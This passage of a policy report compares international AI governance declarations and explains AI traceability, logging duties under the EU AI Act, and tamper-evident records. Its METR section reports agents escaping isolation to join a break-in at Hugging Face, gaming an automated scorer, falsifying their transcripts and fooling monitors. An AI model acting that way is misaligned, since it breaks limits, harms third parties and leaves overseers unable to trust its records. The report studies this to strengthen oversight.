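Five of the nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had already signed the Call for Control. France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had not. The United Kingdom's signature fits its explanation for refusing the Paris Statement in 2025, since the November text covers security much more fully. Germany and the European Commission signed the Call for Control in September but did not sign the November text. Their absence weakens the plan for a common framework, because the Commission supervises the most capable models under the EU's AI Act.

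The United States and China signed neither text. Kratsios's speech at the Security Council suggests why the United States stayed out, although he wasn't discussing the Paris Call. China's reasons are harder to infer, since Fu had called for more cooperation and the Shanghai conference in July had asked leading companies to deploy frontier models safely.

The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Some are not frontier developers in the usual sense. Synthesia, for example, makes AI-generated video, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others built. The disclosure and shutdown clauses therefore apply to fewer than nine companies. Mistral's signature may change the most, because the company had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a safety framework and has now promised again to disclose the risks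 of its models.

Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and all the Chinese developers are missing. Google's absence is the most conspicuous because Google builds some of the world's strongest models and had joined both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Those earlier promises still stand, but a customer comparing Google's models with OpenAI's can't expect Google to publish its findings in the Paris format.

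### The San Francisco Declaration

A week after the Paris meeting, ten countries signed a declaration that treats AI security as a matter of protecting technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative.

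The signatories want to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they agreed to treat the protection of critical supply chains as a shared task. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that they planned five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions.

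This kind of security doesn't require anyone to open a model to review. A chip factory can be well protected from theft even if no outsider has ever tested the model trained on its chips. Security and review can also conflict, because an evaluator who needs access to a model's weights could leak them. The two aims are still compatible, though. Britain and Japan signed both this declaration and the Paris Call, and Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this one and the Call for Control.

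In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security and of politicising the AI supply chain. China had made the same complaint about "exclusive groups" in its 2023 initiative. China has an obvious interest in the matter, but the declaration makes it harder to persuade Beijing that American partners want common safety standards for everyone's benefit.

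### The Dumfries House Principles

The last of the four texts came from outside government. King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles with the participants in confidential talks. It published the principles on 4 December, when the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace.

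Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings. Several cover the same subjects as the earlier declarations. AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", power over it "should not be unaccountable", and human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". The participants also described prudence at the frontier as common sense. Other headings cover the environment, work, education and a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens. None of the ten mentions records, outside evaluators or incident reports.

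Each principle comes with practical implications. One, according to Thesis9, is that when AI plays a part in the most important decisions, for example in medicine, the courts, schools or security, the person affected should be able to appeal to a human. The rejected loan applicant might be able to argue that her case belongs on that list. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation already gave her a similar appeal and a right to learn the reasons, so the principle adds little for her except the support of the companies that build the models.

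Even that support is hard to establish. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers only to people from those companies, and from Amazon, who contributed to the principles. People can help write a text without committing their employers to it. The foundation also said that the principles offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices, and are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

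Google was involved this time, after its absence from Paris. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that Hassabis called the principles an "important initiative" and wanted ten times more resources and talent to go into safety and security research. But it is easier for a company to endorse transparency by design than to promise a disclosure that others can later look for.

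John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but thought engineers still had to put them into practice. For him, this means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and testing and monitoring systems as they change. Stuart Russell also welcomed the principles. According to Thesis9, he told the BBC that after the recent cyberattacks, companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

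### The American alternative

The American government has refused to join the international texts, but in September the White House and the major developers agreed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In early December, the White House's AI task force set deadlines for four of the promises in it, according to LaCasse. Developers are to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

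The Paris Call has no comparable deadlines, so the American arrangement is easier to check on this point. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. Other governments have no part in the arrangement, so a regulator in Nairobi or Oslo would depend on the US government or the companies to share the evaluators' findings.

Britain hopes to bring the two approaches together. In January 2027 it takes over the presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use that role to negotiate a global agreement on AI. Leaders would approve the agreement at their Manchester summit in November 2027, though Burnham has warned that waiting until then would be too slow.

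## What must be recorded for an AI system to be traceable?

The governments and companies that signed the Paris Call want to share information about serious AI incidents, but they can only share what somebody recorded at the time. The declarations give little guidance on what to record. Even the OECD's traceability clause, one of the most detailed, names only "datasets, processes and decisions".

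*Outlining Traceability* (2021), by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, compares how AI principles from around the world use the term "traceability" and works out what it requires of software. Kroll argues that records must show investigators how a system worked, how people built it and for what purpose, so that they help explain why it behaves as it does. A bank with a complete log of every loan refusal would fall short if it had not recorded who chose the training data or what it wanted the model to achieve. Kroll also compared these requirements with existing tools and found gaps.

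### Records from training data to daily use

| Stage | What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Source, collection date, licence and filtering of each dataset | What did the model learn from, and was the developer allowed to use it? |
| Training | Code, settings, dataset versions, and a unique number for each training run and model | Exactly which model is this? |
| Testing | Questions, tools, number of attempts and all results, including failures | What did the developer know about the model's faults? |
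| Release | Who approved it, what evidence they saw and who objected | Who accepted the risk? |
| Inputs and outputs | Time, model version, instructions, data received and answer given | What was the system responding to? |
| Tool use | Each command, the account it ran under and its result | What did the system change in the outside world? |
| Human intervention | Who approved, corrected or stopped an action, when, and what they knew | Could a person have prevented the harm? |

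Records of where training data came from can decide a lawsuit. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal court in California held that training a model on lawfully obtained books was fair use, a defence against copyright claims, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a central library was not. A developer that can't show where its copy of a book came from will find it harder to rely on that defence.

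The book's author is in a weaker position, because the developer holds the evidence of what the model was trained on. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) points out that this summary is the only routine source of information for rights holders, who cannot inspect the training data themselves. The paper analyses 40 laws, court rulings and policy texts from 2019 to 2026, and finds none that gives authors a general right to acknowledgement when a developer trains on their work.

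Training records matter most when someone discovers a fault later. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* recommends giving every dataset and training run a unique identifier. If a hospital then learns that one batch of its X-rays had the wrong labels, the developer can list the models that learned from that batch. Without identifiers, the developer has to guess which models were affected or retrain all of them. A chatbot's version number should change when its standing instructions, filters or available tools change, as well as when the model's weights do, because all of these affect its behaviour.

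Companies tend to keep better records of tests than of the decisions that followed. The AI Act's introductory recitals, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, list what a high-risk system's technical documentation should contain, including the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the provider trained and tested it. The list doesn't include who approved the release, so an investigator could learn that a model failed a test without learning whether the person who released it knew about the failure.

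Human oversight is also easier to claim than to prove. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Better evidence would include a named reviewer, the decisions she has the authority to make, the events that require her to step in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Recording the time of each decision also helps. If a bank employee confirmed 200 refusals in an hour, she spent an average of 18 seconds on each and probably didn't read the files.

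*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 entries from registers of the AI systems that governments use, covering 72 countries. The registers rarely had a field for appeals, risks, legal basis or outside evaluation, and those with many fields often had many left blank. Adding the missing fields requires a new form, while filling in the blank ones requires someone to follow up with the department responsible. These registers describe systems and don't log what they do, but people need to know that an agency is using a system before they can ask for its logs.

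### How can anyone trust the records?

A company under investigation has a reason to alter its records. Engineers have standard methods for making such changes detectable, most of which long predate today's AI.

The simplest way to detect changes to a record is a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. If someone changes a single digit in the file, the hash changes completely. In a hash chain, each record also contains the hash of the record before it, so a person who deletes record 500 has to rewrite record 501 and every later one to hide the gap. A company that controls the whole chain could still rewrite all of it. If it sends the latest hash to a regulator or auditor each day, the recipient can later check that the company hasn't replaced the records, while learning practically nothing about their contents.

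Digital signatures show which person or program made a record. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. For an AI agent, the program that carries out its commands should sign the records, and the agent shouldn't have access to the key. Otherwise the agent could sign a false history of its actions.

Access rules let the agent's software add records but not change them, and let engineers read records but not delete them. The system also logs who has read which records. It helps if the manager who approves the agent's actions doesn't also administer the log.

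Signing and hashing records does not make them true or complete. If an employee enters a false reason for a refusal, the system will sign and preserve the false reason. A hash also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets the most exact official requirements. They apply to high-risk systems, which are either for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, or part of products that already have safety rules and are covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

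| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Providers, who develop a system or sell it under their name | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Article 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same dates |
| Article 26 | Deployers, who use the system in their work | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same dates |
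| Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate content | Mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can read | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |

Under Article 12, the logs must record events relevant to three purposes: identifying when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after sale, and helping deployers monitor its operation. For most systems, the provider must work out which events these are. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

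The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces from a street camera. The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out four minimum entries for these systems:

- the start and end time of each use
- the database against which the system checked the images
- the input that produced a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The bank in the loan example has no such list to follow, so it might log only the date and the score and leave out the model version. A regulator would have a good argument that this breaks the rule, because nobody can identify a substantial change to a system without knowing which version was running. The regulator would not have to argue the point if a police log were missing an entry, because that is a clear breach.

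It can also be unclear who must keep the logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* has the same condition for providers. If a bank's logs are on a cloud company's servers, the bank and the model's provider may each assume the other is keeping them. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns that a system may outlast the contract under which a supplier keeps its logs. The contract should therefore specify who keeps the logs and what happens to them when it ends.

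Six months is a short time to keep logs that are meant to make a system traceable. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator who arrives after a year could find a full account of how a provider tested a model but no record of what the model did to a particular customer. Financial institutions are a partial exception because they keep logs as part of the records that financial law requires. A rejected loan applicant's record may therefore last longer than a rejected job applicant's.

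None of the logging duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them, partly because technical standards were lacking. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and had by then published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rule.

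ISO and the IEC have also worked on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. It is meant to give companies a common way to describe logged events, so that an investigator could compare two suppliers' logs. By October 2026 the EU had no harmonised standard on logging, so a bank preparing for December 2027 still had to decide what a sufficient log contains.

### Marks on AI-generated content

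Someone who sees a fake video of a minister usually has no access to any relevant logs, so evidence of its origin has to be attached to the file. One method is to attach signed metadata, as in the C2PA specification, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed. The metadata records which tool made a picture and how people edited it afterwards. Anyone can check the signature, but a screenshot of the picture does not include the metadata.

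A watermark is a faint pattern in the image or sound itself that software can detect but people don't notice. It is more likely to survive a screenshot, but it holds less information, and heavy editing can destroy it. Using both methods makes it more likely that at least one survives for an investigator to use.

The EU's marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives a deadline of 2 December, which has just passed, for systems that were already on the market. People who use these systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes, according to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human had editorial control. The European Commission supports a voluntary code of practice on how to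 comply.

The European mark only has to show that a machine made the content, while China's rules can also help identify the user. Under either system, a missing mark proves very little, because the content could be a real photograph or a fake whose mark someone has removed.

### Following one action back through the log

In an invented example, a medicines wholesaler uses an AI agent to manage its stock and orders. The agent takes 40,000 actions a day, and each leaves a record of 2 kilobytes, roughly a page of text. That is 80 megabytes a day and about 15 gigabytes in six months, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The serious obstacle is reading the records. At ten seconds per record, one person would need 111 hours to get through a single day's records.

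If an AI agent cancels a clinic's standing order for insulin and the clinic runs out three days later, an investigator works backwards from the cancellation.

1. The tool record shows that the agent sent the cancellation at 2.14 a.m. from the wholesaler's purchasing account. This rules out a mistake by the clinic.
2. The input record shows that a minute earlier the agent had received a notice from the manufacturer that it was discontinuing a product. The notice concerned a different pack size, so the agent seems to have applied it to the wrong order.
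3. The version field contains only the word "latest". The model's supplier released an update that week, and nobody can tell whether the old version or the new one made the mistake.
4. The manufacturer's own AI agent wrote the notice, which was ambiguous. That agent's log might explain the wording, but the manufacturer has no duty to share it, and the two companies' systems gave the message different reference numbers.
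5. Under the wholesaler's rules, a pharmacist must approve any cancellation of a prescription medicine. The log shows "approved" without a name. A manager remembers agreeing by telephone that the agent could approve small orders itself, but nobody wrote this down.

The investigator now knows what happened but can't say who was responsible. The supplier may blame the ambiguous notice, the manufacturer may blame the wholesaler's agent, and the wholesaler's only evidence of who authorized the agent is one manager's memory.

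The wholesaler could have fixed two of the gaps by recording an exact version number and a signed approval, which would add a few hundred bytes to a record. The gap between the two companies is harder to close because both must act. They would need to share a reference number for each message and agree to open their logs after an accident. The common standards that many declarations call for would be useful here.

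### What METR could reconstruct

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents that it meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to take part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators had to follow about 1,200 agents at once. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

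OpenAI provided two main sets of records: a copy of the message board the agents had used, containing more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

With both sets, the investigators could match messages to the agents that had written them. They looked for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly sampled messages, and from this estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

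They could also see how the agents organised themselves. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to that agent. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, and their written reasoning indicated that they wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

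Some of this could be checked against an outside source. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

The records also had serious gaps.

| Weakness in the records | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|
| Transcripts had no times for individual actions | The exact order of events; METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI |
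| Most transcripts had small pieces missing, partly because of system resets | Almost a tenth of the agents' activity on the board |
| At least 96 transcripts contained false entries | Whether subtler falsifications went unnoticed |
| Agents had gained administrator rights over a system hosting the board before OpenAI copied it | Whether they altered old messages, which METR thought unlikely |
| OpenAI had shut down the main model | How that model would behave if investigators questioned or tested it again |

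The false entries are the most troubling of these. Agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they developed ways to make the record show one command while a different one ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and Greenblatt (2026) added in a summary a day later that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Still, an agent that can falsify its record can use the same technique on an investigator.

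An opinion post, *The agents used better integrity primitives*, points out that some agents protected their messages better than OpenAI protected its transcripts. After one agent appeared to impersonate another, several began to sign important messages. At least 19 posted public keys, and the board ended up with 429 signed messages. The post recommends signing each record outside the agent's reach, chaining records with hashes and making sure a reset can't delete history.

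The post is right that nobody can now prove the records are complete and unaltered. That doesn't make METR's main findings unreliable, because changing them would have required consistent changes to the message board and to hundreds of transcripts. The post also disputes a statement in OpenAI's report that the manipulation OpenAI observed did not affect the logs that graders or monitors saw. METR found false entries in the transcripts it received from OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with that statement unless the graders and monitors used different records.

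The records were hard to read because many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes that took some time to catch, and one described a plainly deceptive act too charitably. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found no sign that the agents had lied but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

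OpenAI was also slow to discover what its own records contained. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible on 20 July. The attack had ended a week earlier, so the records could help explain it but were read too late to help stop it.

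The AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems that companies sell or put to use, so they wouldn't have applied to these agents, which were running in a developer's internal test.

### What happened and why

A log shows that an agent cancelled an order or sent a message, but not what in the model led it to do so. The model's written reasoning helps explain this, though models sometimes leave out what influenced them, as the experiments with hints showed. In the Hugging Face case, the written reasoning was probably better evidence than usual, because the agents put great effort into falsifying their recorded actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. They apparently didn't expect the scorer to read it.

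METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning is likely to work. But it also found that companies' actual monitoring systems varied in quality, and that agents could disable or fool them.

Even honest reasoning explains only a single decision, not why training produced a model so willing to cheat. OpenAI and METR left that question outside the scope of the August investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in more depth. Investigators would look for the motives behind the behaviour and how training and use produced them. They would need the training records as well as the transcripts, so Kroll's wider definition is more useful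 here than a requirement to keep logs.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A log used to explain a loan refusal to the applicant also contains her income and debts. A chatbot's log may contain a user's medical symptoms or complaints about an employer. The longer a company keeps these records, the more personal data a thief or curious employee can find in them. The AI Act therefore makes its retention periods subject to data protection law, which generally requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need.

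One solution is to keep the record of an event separate from the identity of the person involved. The bank can replace her name with a code, store the key elsewhere and let investigators combine the two only for a specific complaint. The AI Act has a similar rule for police who use remote biometric identification to search recorded footage for a suspect. If a judge or other authority refuses permission, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. They must still document in the police file that they used the system, so a supervisor can find out about an improper search after the data is deleted.

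Companies can keep full records and still limit who sees them to protect trade secrets. In the August investigation, METR read the unredacted transcripts and gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of the excerpts and removed some information about how the main model was trained and used. METR stated that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing, except where its report noted otherwise.

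This is a reasonable compromise, and it gave the public much more than OpenAI's own account. But it depended on OpenAI's goodwill, because METR had no direct access to the company's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that, while negotiating the published text, it had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A public authority with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

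### Models beyond the maker's sight

The developer of an open-weight model can still keep records of the data, training, tests and release decision, but records of daily use exist only if the person running the model chooses to keep them. A criminal won't keep them, and can usually switch off any watermark the developer added to the software.

An open model can be easier for an honest user to trace. A hospital that runs one on its own computers knows that the version won't change unexpectedly, and it controls the whole log. If the developer publishes a signed hash of the weights, the hospital can also check that nobody has tampered with its copy. After an accident, it could run the same version on the same inputs, which the wholesaler in the invented example couldn't do because its model was recorded only as "latest".

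## Where do the declarations agree, and where do they differ?

Ten of the twelve texts compared below deal with transparency, but only four deal with traceability. Most of the main declarations therefore don't call for keeping the records that investigators would rely on.

### The comparison and its coding rule

Each cell in the comparison has one of four codes, which depend on the verb the signatories used.

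| Code | Meaning | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The text doesn't cover the subject | |
| Mentioned | Signatories name it as a fact, a value or a possibility | "recognise", "note", "support", "may include" |
| Recommended | They ask someone to act, or state a plan of their own | "should", "encourage", "call for", "plan to" |
| Committed | They promise to act themselves | "commit to", "resolve to", "will" |

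A text's code for each subject is based on its strongest clause on that subject, and qualifiers such as "where appropriate" don't lower it. A request for testing that names no reviewer other than the developer counts only as a mention of outside review. Labels on AI-generated content don't count as traceability. "Security risk" covers the security of AI systems, serious misuse and loss of control, and "follow-up" means a later report, meeting or body that would continue the text's work.

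| Text | Transparency | Traceability | Outside review | Shared standards | Incident reporting | Security risk | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2024 version | Recommended | Recommended | Absent | Recommended | Absent | Recommended | Committed |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Absent | Recommended | Committed |
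| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Absent | Recommended | Mentioned | Recommended | Absent | Recommended | Mentioned |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Committed |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Recommended | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Committed | Mentioned |
| Seoul Declaration with annex, 2024 | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Recommended | Mentioned | Mentioned | Recommended |
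| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Recommended | Absent | Mentioned | Recommended | Absent | Recommended | Recommended |
| Global Digital Compact, AI section, 2024 | Committed | Absent | Absent | Recommended | Absent | Mentioned | Committed |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | Committed | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
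| Call for Control, 2026 | Recommended | Absent | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Committed | Absent | Committed | Committed | Committed | Committed | Mentioned |

The OECD's cell for traceability illustrates the coding. A search of the principles for "trace" finds clause 1.5(b), under which "AI actors should ensure traceability". The cell is coded "recommended" because the strong verb "ensure" follows "should", and because the clause applies to AI actors, not to the governments that adopted the text. The clause's qualifier, "appropriate to the context", does not affect the code.

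The neighbouring cell is easier to get wrong because the OECD wrote that AI actors "should commit to transparency". Anyone who only searched for the word "commit" would give it too high a code.

Some other cells are debatable. In the Paris Statement, governments wrote that they "will" continue "the work on AI transparency". This counts as a commitment, although nobody could ever show that a government had broken it. China's initiative says AI should be reviewable but doesn't name a reviewer, so a more generous coder might choose "recommended" for outside review. Prabhakar and colleagues address this problem in their scoring of national policies by tying each score to a specific provision, so readers can dispute it. They also warn that such scores measure written policy rather than what governments do.

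### Transparency spread and traceability didn't

Shared standards, security risk and some kind of follow-up appear in all twelve texts, and transparency in ten. Incident reporting appears in only four.

The four texts that include traceability were all first issued by governments in 2023 or earlier. All four only recommend it, even after the OECD revised its clause in 2024. The Paris Call contains five of the table's twelve commitments but does not include traceability. Its signatories promised to publish findings and share information about incidents, but not to keep the records that both require. China's later texts and the military declarations still call for traceability, so the idea has survived outside the main series of summits.

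One likely reason is that transparency is a flexible term that a government can satisfy with a website, while traceability implies storage costs, retention periods and evidence usable in court. Another likely reason is that the summits concentrated on what a model might do in future, which testers can study before release. Logs are more useful after something has gone wrong, and until 2026 few governments had serious incidents to investigate.

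The verbs show how firmly signatories worded a promise, but not how much it will achieve. The French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The table is consistent with that criticism, because even "committed", its strongest code, carries no penalty.

### Do larger groups agree on less?

A text for 90 governments seems bound to be vaguer than one for nine. One way to test this is to count how many of the seven subjects each text covers with at least a recommendation.

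The seven texts backed by fewer than 30 governments cover 4.1 subjects on average, and the five backed by more cover 3.0. The difference is small for a sample of twelve texts, and there are large exceptions. UNESCO's 193 states made recommendations on six subjects, while the eleven parties to the Seoul Declaration covered two. A day after that declaration, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement that covered four and described severe risks in much more detail.

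The kind of issuer explains more than the number of signatories.

| Issuer | Texts | Parties to each text | Average number of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups formed around frontier AI | Hiroshima code, Call for Control, Paris Call | 8 to 21 | 6.0 |
| Standing organisations | OECD, UNESCO, Global Digital Compact | 47 to 193 | 4.7 |
| Summits | Bletchley, both Seoul texts, Paris Statement, New Delhi | 11 to 92 | 1.8 |

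China did not need anyone else's agreement for its initiative, yet the initiative covers only three subjects and is not among the most detailed declarations. This suggests that the number of signatories is not the main obstacle to detail.

Standing organisations have staff to draft texts and committees to revisit them. The OECD's ministers, for example, instructed a committee to report on the principles by May 2029, five years after the 2024 revision. A summit has a closing date and a host who wants many signatories. In the third group, governments that disliked the subject could stay away, which made a detailed text easier to write but less representative.

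### Who would do the reviewing?

| Reviewer | Texts |
|---|---|
| Developer | Bletchley; Hiroshima code, alongside outsiders |
| Independent evaluator | UNESCO, Hiroshima code, Seoul ministerial statement, Call for Control, Paris Call |
| Public institute or authority | Both Seoul texts, through AI safety institutes; Paris Call, through national authorities |
| International body | Call for Control, as an idea to explore |
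| Nobody named | OECD, China's initiative, Global Digital Compact, Paris Statement, New Delhi |

The Paris Statement uses the word "audit" once, in a list of areas where a new initiative would support technical assistance and training. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada does not specify who would carry out an audit or be subject to one.

Of the twelve texts, only the Paris Call commits its signatories to combining independent evaluators with oversight by a national authority. An evaluator such as METR can only publish a warning, whereas an authority can have the legal power to stop a release.

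None of these texts gives an international body the right to inspect a model. In the Global Digital Compact, states promised a UN scientific panel, which assesses published evidence. The institution proposed in the Call for Control doesn't exist yet.

### What larger studies have found

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, examined 84 documents and found transparency in 73 of them. The other common principles were justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The study also found that the documents differed substantially in how they interpreted these principles and proposed to carry them out, which *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* stresses.

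*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) extended the count to 200 documents and largely confirmed the pattern, adding reliability and safety to the leading principles. It treated transparency, explainability and auditability as a single principle, so its total can't show how many documents included a call for systems that an outsider could audit, the figure that matters most here. Companies and governments wrote most of the documents, and international organisations wrote relatively few.

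Both studies predate the Paris, New Delhi and autumn 2026 texts, so they are now mainly useful as history. Golpayegani and colleagues more recently studied 13 documents that the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and August 2025. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand and identified 75 concepts, of which only 18 appeared in all six. The team then used software to find topics, or groups of related words, in all 13 documents, and found 100 in the EU documents and 58 in the others, with 26 in common.

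The study also describes a change within the EU. Accountability was a core principle for the EU's expert group in 2018, but later documents refer more to compliance, enforcement and the duties of each company in the supply chain. This can be an improvement, because a regulator can check compliance more easily than a general sense of responsibility. However, the study raises the concern that some parties, such as suppliers of data, may escape the new duties.

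Eight of the 13 documents came from EU bodies, and the sample contained no Chinese initiative and none of the summit declarations. The results therefore describe established international organisations better than they describe the field as a whole. Counting concepts also gives "transparency" the same weight whether a government promised it or merely noted it, so the comparison above codes verbs too.

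### Who signs what?

| Text | United States | China | EU | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
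| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only ones that all five signed. New Delhi is also the only one of the twelve texts in which governments neither recommended nor promised anything on the seven subjects.

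The United States signed the first three texts under President Biden. Since then it has joined the New Delhi declaration, which contains no requests to US companies, and the San Francisco declaration, which it organised to protect technology. At the Security Council in September, its representative raised a general objection, saying that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. That objection applies more to the Call for Control, which proposes an international institution, than to the Paris Call, which relies on national authorities.

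China joins texts that are open to nearly everyone and has stayed out of the smaller ones, which fits its stated opposition to "exclusive groups" and its preference for the United Nations. But that preference can't fully explain its absence from the Call for Control, because the leaders who launched the Call addressed their most ambitious request to UN members and left the text open for other countries to endorse.

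The EU signed six of the eight declarations. Signing is easier for the EU than for others, because the AI Act already imposes legal duties on many of the same subjects. The European Commission's absence from the Paris Call is harder to explain, and the text published by Government.nl gives no reason for it.

Britain said in 2025 that the Paris Statement lacked substance on governance and national security, and it signed the Paris Call, which has more substance on both subjects. Three days after signing the Call, it announced a further agreement with Norway on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain also signed in New Delhi, which does not fit this pattern.

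India emphasises access and autonomy. The *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, from the Indian public information portal Vikaspedia, highlights the equitable sharing of benefits and respect for national sovereignty. But India's ministers also accepted the Seoul statement, which addresses severe risk.

### Do the same words mean the same thing?

Golpayegani and colleagues identify a problem they call "same terminology, different values". Governments agree that AI should be "trustworthy" but disagree about what deserves trust. Translation can hide such disagreements from negotiators.

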